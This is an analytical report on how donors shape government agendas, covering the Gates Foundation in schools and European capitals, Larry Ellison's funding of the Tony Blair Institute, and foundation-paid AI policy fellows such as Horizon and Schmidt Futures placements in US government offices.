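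The evaluation found that many cities kept a chief resilience officer after the original grant for the job ran out, and cities had produced nearly 80 strategies by the time the programme closed. But they lost the shared staff, the outside consultants and much of the network that had supported the officers, so the remaining officers had less help to carry out the strategies.

A host that takes over a salary may not have wanted the post before the grant. City leaders told the evaluators of the resilience officer programme that it had changed how they thought, and that they had become better at connecting social problems with decisions about infrastructure. If so, some cities paid for the post because the grant had persuaded them of its value. Leaders who hoped for more Rockefeller money had a reason to praise the programme, but their willingness to spend their own city's money is stronger evidence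 that they valued it.

Donor funding for state lawyers can end long before the climate lawsuits they work on. A *Special Assistant Attorney General* job notice from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office offers one year of work, with more to follow only "if funding remains available". Two years after Ellison sued the oil companies, the parties were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. If the donor left, the office would have to abandon the case or assign its own lawyers to it, leaving them less time for other work, possibly for a decade.

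### Does it matter who picks the subject?

| Programme | Donor's money | Planned reach | Who chose the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation teams, 2011 | $24 million | 5 cities | The mayor |
| Innovation teams, 2014 | $45 million | 14 cities | The mayor |
| What Works Cities, 2015 | $42 million | 100 cities | The city, though all the help concerned data |
| State legal fellows, 2017 | $6 million | 10 lawyers | The donor chose the field and the attorney general chose the cases |
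| 100 Resilient Cities, 2013 | $164 million | 100 cities | The donor chose the theme and each city wrote its own strategy |

As expected, the programmes differ in how freely staff can be reassigned. An innovation team can move from housing to policing when a new mayor takes office, but a climate lawyer who moves to consumer fraud is no longer doing the job the donor is paying for. In the offsetting model, a gift that can be spent on any mayoral priority has almost no restriction for the city to undo.

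There is much less evidence on results. No study has compared the whole agenda of a city that had an innovation team, or of a law office that had a fellow, with what it would have been without one. Recipients also differed from non-recipients before they received anything. The Bloomberg-funded lawyers went to attorneys general who were already fighting for the cause, and New York, the clearest case, had begun its campaign almost two years before the centre opened. If the university had offered these attorneys general lawyers with no restrictions on their work, several might have assigned them to much the same cases.

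The breadth of the subject and the size of the office may matter as much as who chose the subject. "Environmental matters" covers lead paint, truck fumes and oil companies, so an attorney general with a large environmental bureau could easily assign the fellow to work the office had already planned. A Senate office with one person on technology would find that much harder with a fellow restricted to catastrophic risks from AI.

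## What insiders say in interviews

Interviews are the most direct way to look for the influence that theories of agenda power describe, in which nobody gives an order. A contract can state who assigns a donor-funded lawyer's work, but only someone who worked in the office might know whether a manager dropped an idea because the donor might dislike it. People who agree to talk may have careers to protect or grudges, though, and they can be wrong about why a decision was made.

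### How foundation officers see their own influence

Megan Tompkins-Stange, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, conducted sixty interviews of about an hour each between 2010 and 2015 for *Policy Patrons* (2016), her book on how the Gates, Broad, Kellogg and Ford foundations tried to change American schools. In a review of the book, Morey (2016) lists a foundation president, directors and programme officers among the interviewees, along with academics, consultants and grantees. Tompkins-Stange also read the foundations' grant databases and worked for 18 months at a large foundation that the book does not name.

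The interviewees said that Gates and Broad usually set the goal themselves and held grantees to measurable results, which Tompkins-Stange calls an outcome-oriented approach in *Silver Bullets and Solutionism in Education Philanthropy* (2016). They said grantees kept more control at Kellogg and Ford, which were more field-oriented.

| | Gates and Broad | Kellogg and Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The foundation | People working in the field |
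| Preferred partners | Mayors, school superintendents, senators | Students, parents, teachers, community groups |
| View of the problem | Technical, with a solution that experts can find | Tangled up with culture and power |
| Evidence of success | Numbers | Numbers and qualitative evidence |

In a talk named after the book *Policy Patrons*, Tompkins-Stange (2017) quoted one interviewee from the outcome-oriented side who said, "We treat our grantees as contractors." Another said that Eli Broad would give a school money only if he saw test scores rise by at least 5% in a year. Someone at Ford did not want to "come up with the answer and sell it", and thought almost every other foundation did.

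A foundation that sets the goal has more direct control over an agenda, but one that leaves the goal open still influences it. Ford still decides which community groups to fund, and a group that campaigns for racial equity will probably spend its grant on that work. Ford gave grantees more freedom than Broad did but was just as open about wanting to change policy, while Kellogg and, until 2008, Gates preferred to keep their own names out of it and work through grantees.

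Someone at the Gates Foundation recalled that when the Obama administration published its education plans, a senior colleague remarked, with a "twinkle" in their eye, on how lucky it was that the plans were so compatible with the foundation's. Staff would not claim credit aloud, even among themselves. In another anecdote, a visitor from the foundation who was speaking at the federal Department of Education accidentally said "the Gates administration", to much laughter.

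These stories show that some insiders thought the foundation had influenced the government, but they are weaker evidence that it had. The administration may have reached the same views independently, and people whose job is to change policy have a reason to believe they succeeded. The person who told the first story also said the foundation could sway public conversations and mobilise resources "without robust debate". That remark is more credible because an employee gains little by inventing such a criticism.

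Interviewees also described a less noticeable influence. One said that education reform had absorbed a managerial mindset that was "not recognized as an ideology in its own right". When a reporter asked Bill Gates about his foundation's support for the Common Core, a set of shared standards for American schools, for example, he replied, "These are not political things," and described the work as applying expertise. Officials who come to see a donor's preferred approach as common sense will stop looking for others. Tompkins-Stange does not blame foundations alone for this, since governments had by then spent about thirty years adopting management methods from business.

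Tompkins-Stange promised every interviewee anonymity because foundations face legal limits on political work and staff could get into trouble. Winning their trust still took years, and in *Getting In*, Tompkins-Stange (2016) credits endorsements from well-connected mentors. Tompkins-Stange told the 2017 audience that the choice of four foundations depended on access. The book may therefore overrepresent foundations, and people within them, that were comfortable with a sympathetic academic.

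Anonymity also makes the interviews harder for readers to judge, because they cannot tell whether two striking quotations came from the same person or whether the speaker had any part in the decision. Morey, a historian who can cite board minutes and letters, accepts that a scholar of living institutions may need anonymous sources, but argues that foundations should open their records so that researchers depend less on such sources. A bigger limitation for studying agenda capture is that most of the interviews were with donors and people around them. Tompkins-Stange spoke to some policymakers, but the book is a much better guide to what foundations wanted than to what education officials would have done without them.

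### The Gates Foundation in European capitals

*The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (de Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025) is the most detailed study of how the foundation deals with European governments. It relies on public records from France, Germany and the United Kingdom and contains no interviews. It says interviews would be essential for a fuller picture, but the foundation is opaque and its staff seem reluctant to talk to researchers. It also cites the "Bill Chill", an earlier scholar's name for the reluctance of people who depend on the foundation's money to criticise it.

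The foundation opened a London office in 2010 and a Berlin office in 2018, and has representatives in Paris, Brussels and Stockholm. Between 2020 and 2023 its representatives met ministers or the most senior civil servants in four British departments at least 37 times, including eight meetings with the prime minister. About nine meetings a year is a lot for a charity, though the researchers do not say how often the same ministers and civil servants met drug companies or other aid organisations. In Germany, where the government does not publish comparable records, the foundation declared €4.1 million of spending on lobbying in 2023 and registered 26 staff to deal with politicians.

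Some of these relationships led to formal agreements. In 2011 the foundation promised to match an increase in Germany's donation to Gavi, the vaccine body it had helped create. It signed a broader agreement with the German development ministry in 2017, and agreements with France's development agency in 2016 and 2023. Britain's development department agreed to a framework for joint research. The matching offer is the clearest case of possible influence over spending, though it would have had no effect if Germany had already planned to give that much.

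The foundation awarded UK recipients $3.55 billion in 1,399 grants between 1997 and 2024. More than half went to universities and research institutes. British public agencies, including the medicines regulator and Public Health England, received just over $62 million, or less than 2%, and the government's aid department received no direct grants. In France and Germany, by contrast, roughly a third of the foundation's money went to the national development agencies.

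In Britain, most of the Gates Foundation's money goes to organisations outside government. It pays for research that officials read, charities that lobby them and newspapers that cover their decisions. The researchers examined 261 grants that the foundation labelled as policy and advocacy, from which British recipients received $267 million. The Guardian received $12 million for reporting on development and health. Save the Children got about a third of its British policy and advocacy budget from the foundation in 2021 and 2022.

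Focus 2030, a French organisation that promotes the UN's development goals, was far more dependent. It started in 2017 with $833,000 from the Gates Foundation for its first four months, and the foundation has since supplied more than 90% of its budget. Its staff would be good people to ask whether fear of losing a donor keeps organisations quiet. The records can't show whether they avoid any subject, and an organisation founded with a donor's money may never have disagreed with the donor.

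de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues conclude that the foundation practises "network diplomacy". Like a state with embassies, it cultivates ministers directly while also funding the researchers, charities and media outlets that ministers listen to. As more organisations join the network, its preferred solutions come to look like a consensus and alternatives fade. The researchers consider this very successful at winning political support, although they don't portray governments as victims. A former British development minister called the relationship a "symbiotic partnership", and governments benefited from the publicity and from the foundation's contributions to projects they already supported.

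The records prove that the foundation had regular access and paid many organisations that shape debate, but not that ministers changed their minds as a result. Jeff Raikes, then the foundation's chief executive, told a British parliamentary committee in 2011 that it could be hard to say "who influenced whom". One of the network's main purposes was to maintain public support for foreign aid, yet several large donor countries have slashed their aid budgets since 2023, which suggests that its power is limited. The foundation might still have affected how governments divided the remaining money.

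### Ellison's money and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a non-profit that the former British prime minister founded, advises more than 45 governments. Its turnover in 2024 was $161.3 million, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), and more than 90% of its 122 active projects involved technology. One of its major donors is the personal foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments.

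Journalists at Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports, which both specialise in investigations, spoke to 29 people who worked at TBI or had left it. Most of these people asked not to be named. The journalists also obtained government documents through freedom of information requests. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) reported in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged TBI at least £257 million since 2021. The think tank Policy Exchange, by comparison, had an income of £4.3 million in 2023–24. The £257 million includes pledges, so it doesn't show how much of TBI's budget Ellison funded in any one year.

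Several former staff said the money had changed the institute. Oracle employees began arranging meetings to "scope out opportunities", and one person described being drawn into "tech sales and tech PR". Another recalled that Kenyan officials had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry". Some worried that governments would accept Oracle services that were free at first and then come to depend on them. Two employees said sections about risks had started to disappear from their draft reports.

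Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who worked on Covid vaccine delivery in Africa in 2022 and 2023, was willing to be named. He said senior colleagues had dismissed concerns about unreliable electricity and cybersecurity, and that TBI had encouraged countries with widespread hunger to commit to "fancy projects like using drones and AI". His testimony is stronger than an anonymous complaint because TBI and his former colleagues know who made the claims and can dispute them.

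In the British version, an anonymous former senior adviser said that Oracle and TBI were "inseparable" on technology policy. The version from Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom that helped lead the coalition supporting the reporting, also quotes the adviser as saying that TBI's job was to go to developing economies and "sell them Larry Ellison's gear". Without that sentence, the quotation could describe a close partnership rather than a sales team. Outsiders can't ask the adviser for evidence without knowing who it is.

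TBI denied the central charge, saying that it and Oracle were separate, that they worked together to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that it did not promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. It said that governments alone choose their suppliers. Oracle and Ellison's foundation did not respond to the reporters. A TBI executive had earlier told the media that there was no conflict of interest and that donations were "ringfenced". That suggests Ellison's money was earmarked, and it would help to know what it was earmarked for.

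### What documents confirm about TBI

Government documents confirm that TBI had unusual access to British ministers. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that AI was "the UK's economic future" and encouraged him to meet a research institute that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle emailed officials telling them to work with TBI on a planned national data library, and attached TBI's "initial scoping work". The governing Labour Party had already promised the library in its manifesto, but as little more than an idea. TBI therefore had a chance to shape the library, but the email is not evidence that TBI put it on the government's agenda. TBI had advised Labour in opposition, so its influence may have started earlier.

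Health policy is a similar case. In May 2024 TBI proposed a single point of access to National Health Service (NHS) patient data, hosted by an organisation outside the NHS. After the election, officials appointed TBI's health policy director to a working group for the government's ten-year health plan, and the plan included both ideas. But the host was to be Wellcome, a medical research charity, rather than Oracle.

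TBI's own papers are harder to reconcile with its denial. In an August 2024 paper, it wrote that there were "good reasons" to build new digital health records on an existing system that Oracle ran, and called a rival system from Palantir "a controversial option". TBI's staff may have thought Oracle's system was better, but the paper favoured a major donor's company on a question in which that company had a commercial interest.

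TBI also paid the salary of a fellow, Tom Westgarth, while Westgarth was on the small team in the technology department that worked on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin report in *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair* that a former director of TBI's digital government unit became a special adviser in the same department in September 2025. The adviser had moved to another think tank in between, and the government would have paid the salary, so this was ordinary movement between think tanks and politics rather than donor-funded staffing.

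Blair's enthusiasm for technology probably made TBI attractive to Ellison, whose money then allowed the institute to act on it in many more countries. TBI was already working on a draft AI policy for Ethiopia in 2020, before the gifts counted in the investigation's total. The draft called for self-driving cars, although the country was close to civil war. TBI's financial documents show that it offered technology support in one in five of its portfolio countries in 2020 and more than four in five in 2022, which closely fits the former staff's account. The pandemic may also have contributed to this growth by increasing demand for digital health systems.

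Timing can also mislead in smaller ways. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that NHS data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later TBI published a report that used the same word about Britain's data infrastructure. This shows little more than that Ellison and TBI agreed, because TBI had complained about access to NHS data nine months earlier, and two weeks is a short time to write a report.

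The 29 interviewees are few compared with the 786 people TBI employed on average in 2024, let alone everyone who had left. Some had quit over Ellison's influence, and unhappy people are more likely to contact a journalist. Their accounts are more convincing about what they saw themselves, such as meetings with Oracle, than about why Ellison gave the money. McTague separately reported that a TBI executive vice president sat on Oracle's board, which supports their accounts of close ties between TBI and Oracle.

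### New questions in 2026

In September 2026, Amin and Geoghegan (2026) used internal documents in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”* to show that TBI's corporate donors paid at least $25,000 a year to join a network whose benefits included "networking" around party conferences. Members included Microsoft, Amazon, Uber and BP. Fourteen ministers were due to speak at TBI's conference events that autumn. Bright (2026) also reported from Liverpool, in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference*, that technology companies had sponsored and appeared on TBI panels.

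A former employee told the reporters that a colleague had warned staff not to make it seem that companies were paying for access. TBI said that it had done nothing improper, did not lobby for members and had a rigorous policy on independence. A few days later, *Tony's minor tantrum* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported a source's claim that at least one company had paid £500,000. TBI accused the reporters of a partisan agenda and refused to answer further questions. The $25,000 fee appears in TBI's own documents, while the £500,000 figure depends on an unnamed source.

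This evidence concerns companies rather than foundations, but it is relevant to how much TBI depends on Ellison. TBI says diversified funding strengthens its independence. That protection would be weaker if the new donors also sold technology to governments, because TBI would have the same reason to avoid criticising any of them.

### Where the accounts agree

| | *Policy Patrons* | Gates in Europe | TBI investigation |
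|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 60, from foundations and the circles around them | None | 29 current and former TBI staff |
| Anonymous? | All | No interviews | Most |
| Main documents | Grant databases and archives | Meeting records, lobby registers, agreements and grants | Accounts, internal papers and released government records |
| Whose view is thin or missing | Public officials | Officials, grantees and foundation staff | Ellison, Oracle and serving officials |

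The evidence is strongest on access. Gates and Broad officers said they sought out powerful people, and meeting records and released emails confirm that the Gates Foundation and TBI had regular contact with ministers. The evidence is also reasonably consistent on shared assumptions, which matter because a donor who shares an official's assumptions has little need to apply pressure. One Gates official joked to Tompkins-Stange, "We wish there was an app for that", and former TBI staff described a similar confidence in technology, though less approvingly.

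Self-censorship is harder to establish. The "Bill Chill" is partly inferred from people's silence, but they may have been busy or had nothing to complain about. The missing risk sections at TBI are more specific evidence, but if senior staff deleted them, that was ordinary censorship by managers. Tompkins-Stange reports that foundations train programme officers to be pleasant and hide doubt or dissatisfaction, which might help explain how self-censorship begins. Grantees are left to guess what the donor thinks, and cautious ones will guess on the safe side. Dated drafts with tracked changes would be far better evidence than anyone's memory.

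The cases differ most in what the donor could gain. Ellison's fortune comes from a company that sells to the governments TBI advises, so even honest advice to buy more technology could make him richer. Most critics of the Gates Foundation's work in schools and global health worry instead about its judgement and power. The difference matters for public offices too, because disclosing a donor's shareholdings would help with financial conflicts of interest but do almost nothing about poor judgement or too much power.

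The two donors also overlap. TBI has received $27 million from the Gates Foundation, according to de Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues. The foundation's public grant record, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025), lists another $350,000, given in November 2025 to strengthen the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute and make it a hub for AI in health. The project should last until about the end of 2027, so researchers can still ask the Ethiopian staff how they would have spent the money if nobody had specified health.

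## Foundation-paid AI staff in the US government

The fellow whom the Tony Blair Institute paid to work on Britain's AI plan has many counterparts in Washington. Since 2021 donors have helped pay for technology specialists in the White House, federal agencies and Congress. Critics say that money from Eric Schmidt, and from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has steered AI policy in this way. The evidence is weaker than for WHO or the election grants. It consists of journalism, senators' letters, tax filings and a few released documents, which show who paid for a person more clearly than what that person changed.

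Many of the appointments in federal agencies rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets an agency borrow someone from a university, non-profit or other government for a temporary post, called an IPA assignment. The home organisation usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse it.

### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

In March 2022 Politico reported that money from Schmidt Futures had helped pay staff at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Schmidt Futures was legally a company, and companies cannot sponsor assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Its money went through the Federation of American Scientists, whose Day One Project paid fellows to work in government.

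The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator investigating the use of IPA assignments, quotes an August 2021 email in which an OSTP official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. Aidinoff was a fellow for six weeks, and the fellowship ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House* gave the impression that Schmidt was paying the chief of staff, which overstates the arrangement.

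The email suggests that officials chose someone they already knew and then found a donor to pay, so it is poor evidence that Schmidt picked White House staff. But it shows that officials linked a particular donor to a particular salary, which a pooled fund is supposed to prevent.

OSTP's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint and told Politico that the legal team had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures". Wallace was well placed to see the problem, but the published remarks describe a risk of influence without identifying a decision that the money changed.

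Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) that it was one of 20 contributors to the fund, that a neutral party distributed the money, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It also said that OSTP had been short of money for decades and that the government had used pooled donations to staff agencies for more than 25 years.

One of 20 contributors could supply 5% of a fund or 90%, so the number of contributors means little without the amounts. Schmidt Futures was a company and did not have to publish its grants. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Federation listed Schmidt Futures first among its funders. Its report *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* also cited an article that credited Schmidt Futures with leading the effort to create the Day One Project.

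The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows in government posts through the Federation. At least six worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy, one worked on hiring at the White House budget office, and another dealt with immigration policy and AI. The Project linked many of these jobs to companies in which Schmidt had invested. Schmidt's portfolio was so broad, though, that almost any technology job in government would overlap with something he owned. His stake in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, is a more specific concern.

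Few of these fellows seem to have worked on AI policy. Schmidt probably had more influence on it as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that boasted of inspiring "hundreds of bills". Winters, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, complained that the commission pushed for more AI spending and competition with China while neglecting people harmed by automated decisions.

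OSTP's own work on AI suggests that Schmidt's money had not captured its agenda. In October 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which deals with discrimination, privacy and other harms from systems already in use, even though a think tank that Schmidt funded had already dismissed protective AI regulation as "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

### Who pays for Horizon

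The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a better test because it focuses mainly on AI and biotechnology. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

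Tax records largely show who funded Horizon in its first year. The table combines annual totals from Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* with the grants to Horizon that other organisations reported, listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Year | Horizon's revenue | Horizon's spending | Largest matching grants on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
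| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | None above $125,000 |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

All of Horizon's contributions in its first year seem to have come from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropic network. Its 2022 tax return does not name its donors, but the size of the main gift can be inferred from the IRS test of whether a charity has broad public support. For that test, a charity must subtract anything a single donor gave above 2% of the total. Horizon received $11,937,990, of which 2% is $238,760, and it subtracted $11,599,230. If one donor accounts for the whole subtraction, that donor gave $11,837,990, which is exactly what Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, reported granting to Horizon. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

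Grantable dates the Good Ventures grant to 2023, so adding it to Horizon's 2022 income would count the same money twice. Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for 2022. The income on Horizon's 2022 return cannot include that money, and the amount exceeds the total contributions Horizon reported for 2023, so the two sets of records must differ in timing or accounting.

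The sources of Horizon's later money are harder to identify. Grants from the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable equal more than four-fifths of Horizon's 2024 revenue. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose donors recommend grants but whose tax records list the charity as the giver. The original donors could be Moskovitz and Tuna, people who disagree with them, or both.

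Good Ventures gave its grant as general support, and Horizon ended 2024 with $20 million in assets, equal to nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. This reserve gives Horizon less reason to fear losing any one donor. Horizon could still feel loyal to the donor that created it, but an immediate need for money is not a plausible source of donor influence.

### How a fellow reaches an office

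Horizon gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking, then introduces them to possible hosts. Fellows and hosts both decide whether the match suits them. Opportunity Desk reports that most fellows in the 2026 programme could expect several offers. Applicants choose between Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, but recent graduates can go only to think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). By the end of 2025, Horizon had placed more than 150 people in policy work.

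In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that fellows and hosts decide what to work on. He also said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. One early fellow had helped run a government programme that sent out free Covid tests. Others had studied how to audit AI tools for fairness or worked on technology infrastructure in Africa. Zwetsloot chose these examples, but they suggest that Horizon does not exist only to promote fear of AI catastrophe.

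Horizon still controls who becomes a fellow, what they learn and which offices they meet. Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said that candidates did not need to share any particular worldview. Advertising can also shape who applies. A website for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Many of the movement's members worry about advanced AI.

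Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended the fellowship by pointing to similar programmes, including TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists with members and committees of Congress. TechCongress covers technology more broadly and has no think-tank track like Horizon's. If offices with a TechCongress fellow took up catastrophic risk as often as offices with a Horizon fellow, having a technologist would explain that attention better than Horizon's particular interests would. However, the two programmes are financially linked. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a $240,000 fellowship grant from Horizon to TechCongress, as well as $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, the group that had passed along Schmidt's money.

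Horizon's newest and narrower programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, launched in mid-2026 and places experienced people in executive offices to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 most Horizon fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot said he did not want to attract people who would later refuse government pay. A senior fellow who moved onto the General Schedule at its 2025 maximum would take a pay cut of at least 22%, so a host might lose a senior fellow it wanted to keep.

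Such a narrow programme could distort an office's priorities, but the White House had given agencies new AI security duties before Horizon announced the programme. An office that had to do this work anyway could well have used unrestricted money to hire the same person.

### What reporters found in Congress

Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied on most for AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal while he was developing a plan to license advanced AI companies. Others worked for congressional committees and for the defence, homeland security and state departments.

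The host offices said that they were in charge. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, but insisted that the senator made independent decisions. These answers establish who had formal authority, but they don't show how much influence the fellows had, because an elected official can be independent and still depend on one adviser to explain a technical subject.

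Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a separate foundation.

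Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on controls on exports of advanced computer chips to China. Horizon's profiles described a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked on "supporting export controls". They also described a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, who had researched how export controls could reduce risks from AI and biology. Both fellows later received offers to stay in government.

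The newspaper also pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Horizon replied that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that only the hosts direct the fellows' work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

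The spread of foundation-paid staff across parties is good evidence against partisan bias, but it is little help in judging whether donors set the agenda, since a donor who wanted Congress to take up a subject would want allies in both parties.

### Georgetown and the Buchanan assignment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, depended on one donor more heavily than Horizon does now. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and these grants made up almost all of its funding. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and used an IPA assignment to bring in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity.

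Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy therefore did not provide Buchanan to the White House for free, and Buchanan was not a placed fellow in the way Horizon's fellows are.

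Reimbursement also suggests that the government wanted the work, since it could have spent the money on something else.

A weaker but still reasonable complaint is that a donor who pays for a field's experts can affect whom the government later finds to hire, even without paying anyone inside it. Open Philanthropy's $97 million built the institution where Buchanan ran a research programme and from which Matheny hired him. But Matheny already knew Buchanan as a colleague, so he did not need a donor's prompting to hire him.

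Semafor, a news site, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of Biden's attempt to restrict chip exports. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### The Cruz letters and the Anthropic stake

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the commerce and transportation departments about IPA staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the White House had announced that agencies had completed every action then due under Biden's executive order on AI, although they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz reasoned that outside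 fellows must have helped. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reports that he asked the agencies about any such staff.

The number of hires is weak evidence, because existing civil servants could have done much of the work. Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation (2024) cited Politico's article on the wider network. Cruz warned that fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration from the inside. By September 2024, Matheny was head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. That month Cruz also asked him to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

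The charge of corporate influence depends on Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI industry, since it was not an AI company itself. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. When Politico published its investigation, a senior officer of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just become a trustee of a body that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. RAND described Matheny's role as financially disinterested.

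In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his stake in Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer largely rebuts the claim that he would profit personally, but the charity still has a financial interest in Anthropic, because a 10% rise in a $500 million stake would give it another $50 million to spend.

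The industry ties could have mattered even if no one acted for money. People who fund the same research, sit on the same boards and worry about the same dangers may come to see policy in similar ways. Moving the shares would not change this selection effect.

### Did fellows raise the profile of catastrophic risk?

Some critics of the fellows' effect on AI policy fear that a focus on catastrophic risk has drawn attention away from harms that AI already causes, while others think the talk of catastrophe helps leading AI companies keep competitors out. Both claims could be true, but different evidence would support each.

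| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda capture | The office works on the funder's subject when it would have used unrestricted help for something else | Plans and job advertisements from before the fellow arrived; subjects the office dropped |
| Subsidy | Offices already active on AI get fellows and then do more | The office's earlier record; how much more it produced afterwards |
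| Selection | Donor, fellow and host held similar views before the money arrived | Views they published earlier; how Horizon chose people and hosts |
| Help for AI companies | Officials favour the companies even when concern about catastrophe points the other way | Cases in which the funder's stated aims and the companies' interests conflict |

The placements in the Senate fit the subsidy theory best. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon existed. Schumer's group was the obvious place to go for anyone who wanted to work on AI law, and its members clearly needed experts. Blumenthal's partner on the licensing plan was Josh Hawley, a Republican whom Politico did not list as a host.

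Licensing also had the support of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had urged Congress to adopt it. But some of the support for the underlying concern was linked to Open Philanthropy, which had given $5.2 million to the group that organised a May 2023 letter warning of a "risk of extinction" from AI. People at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the letter.

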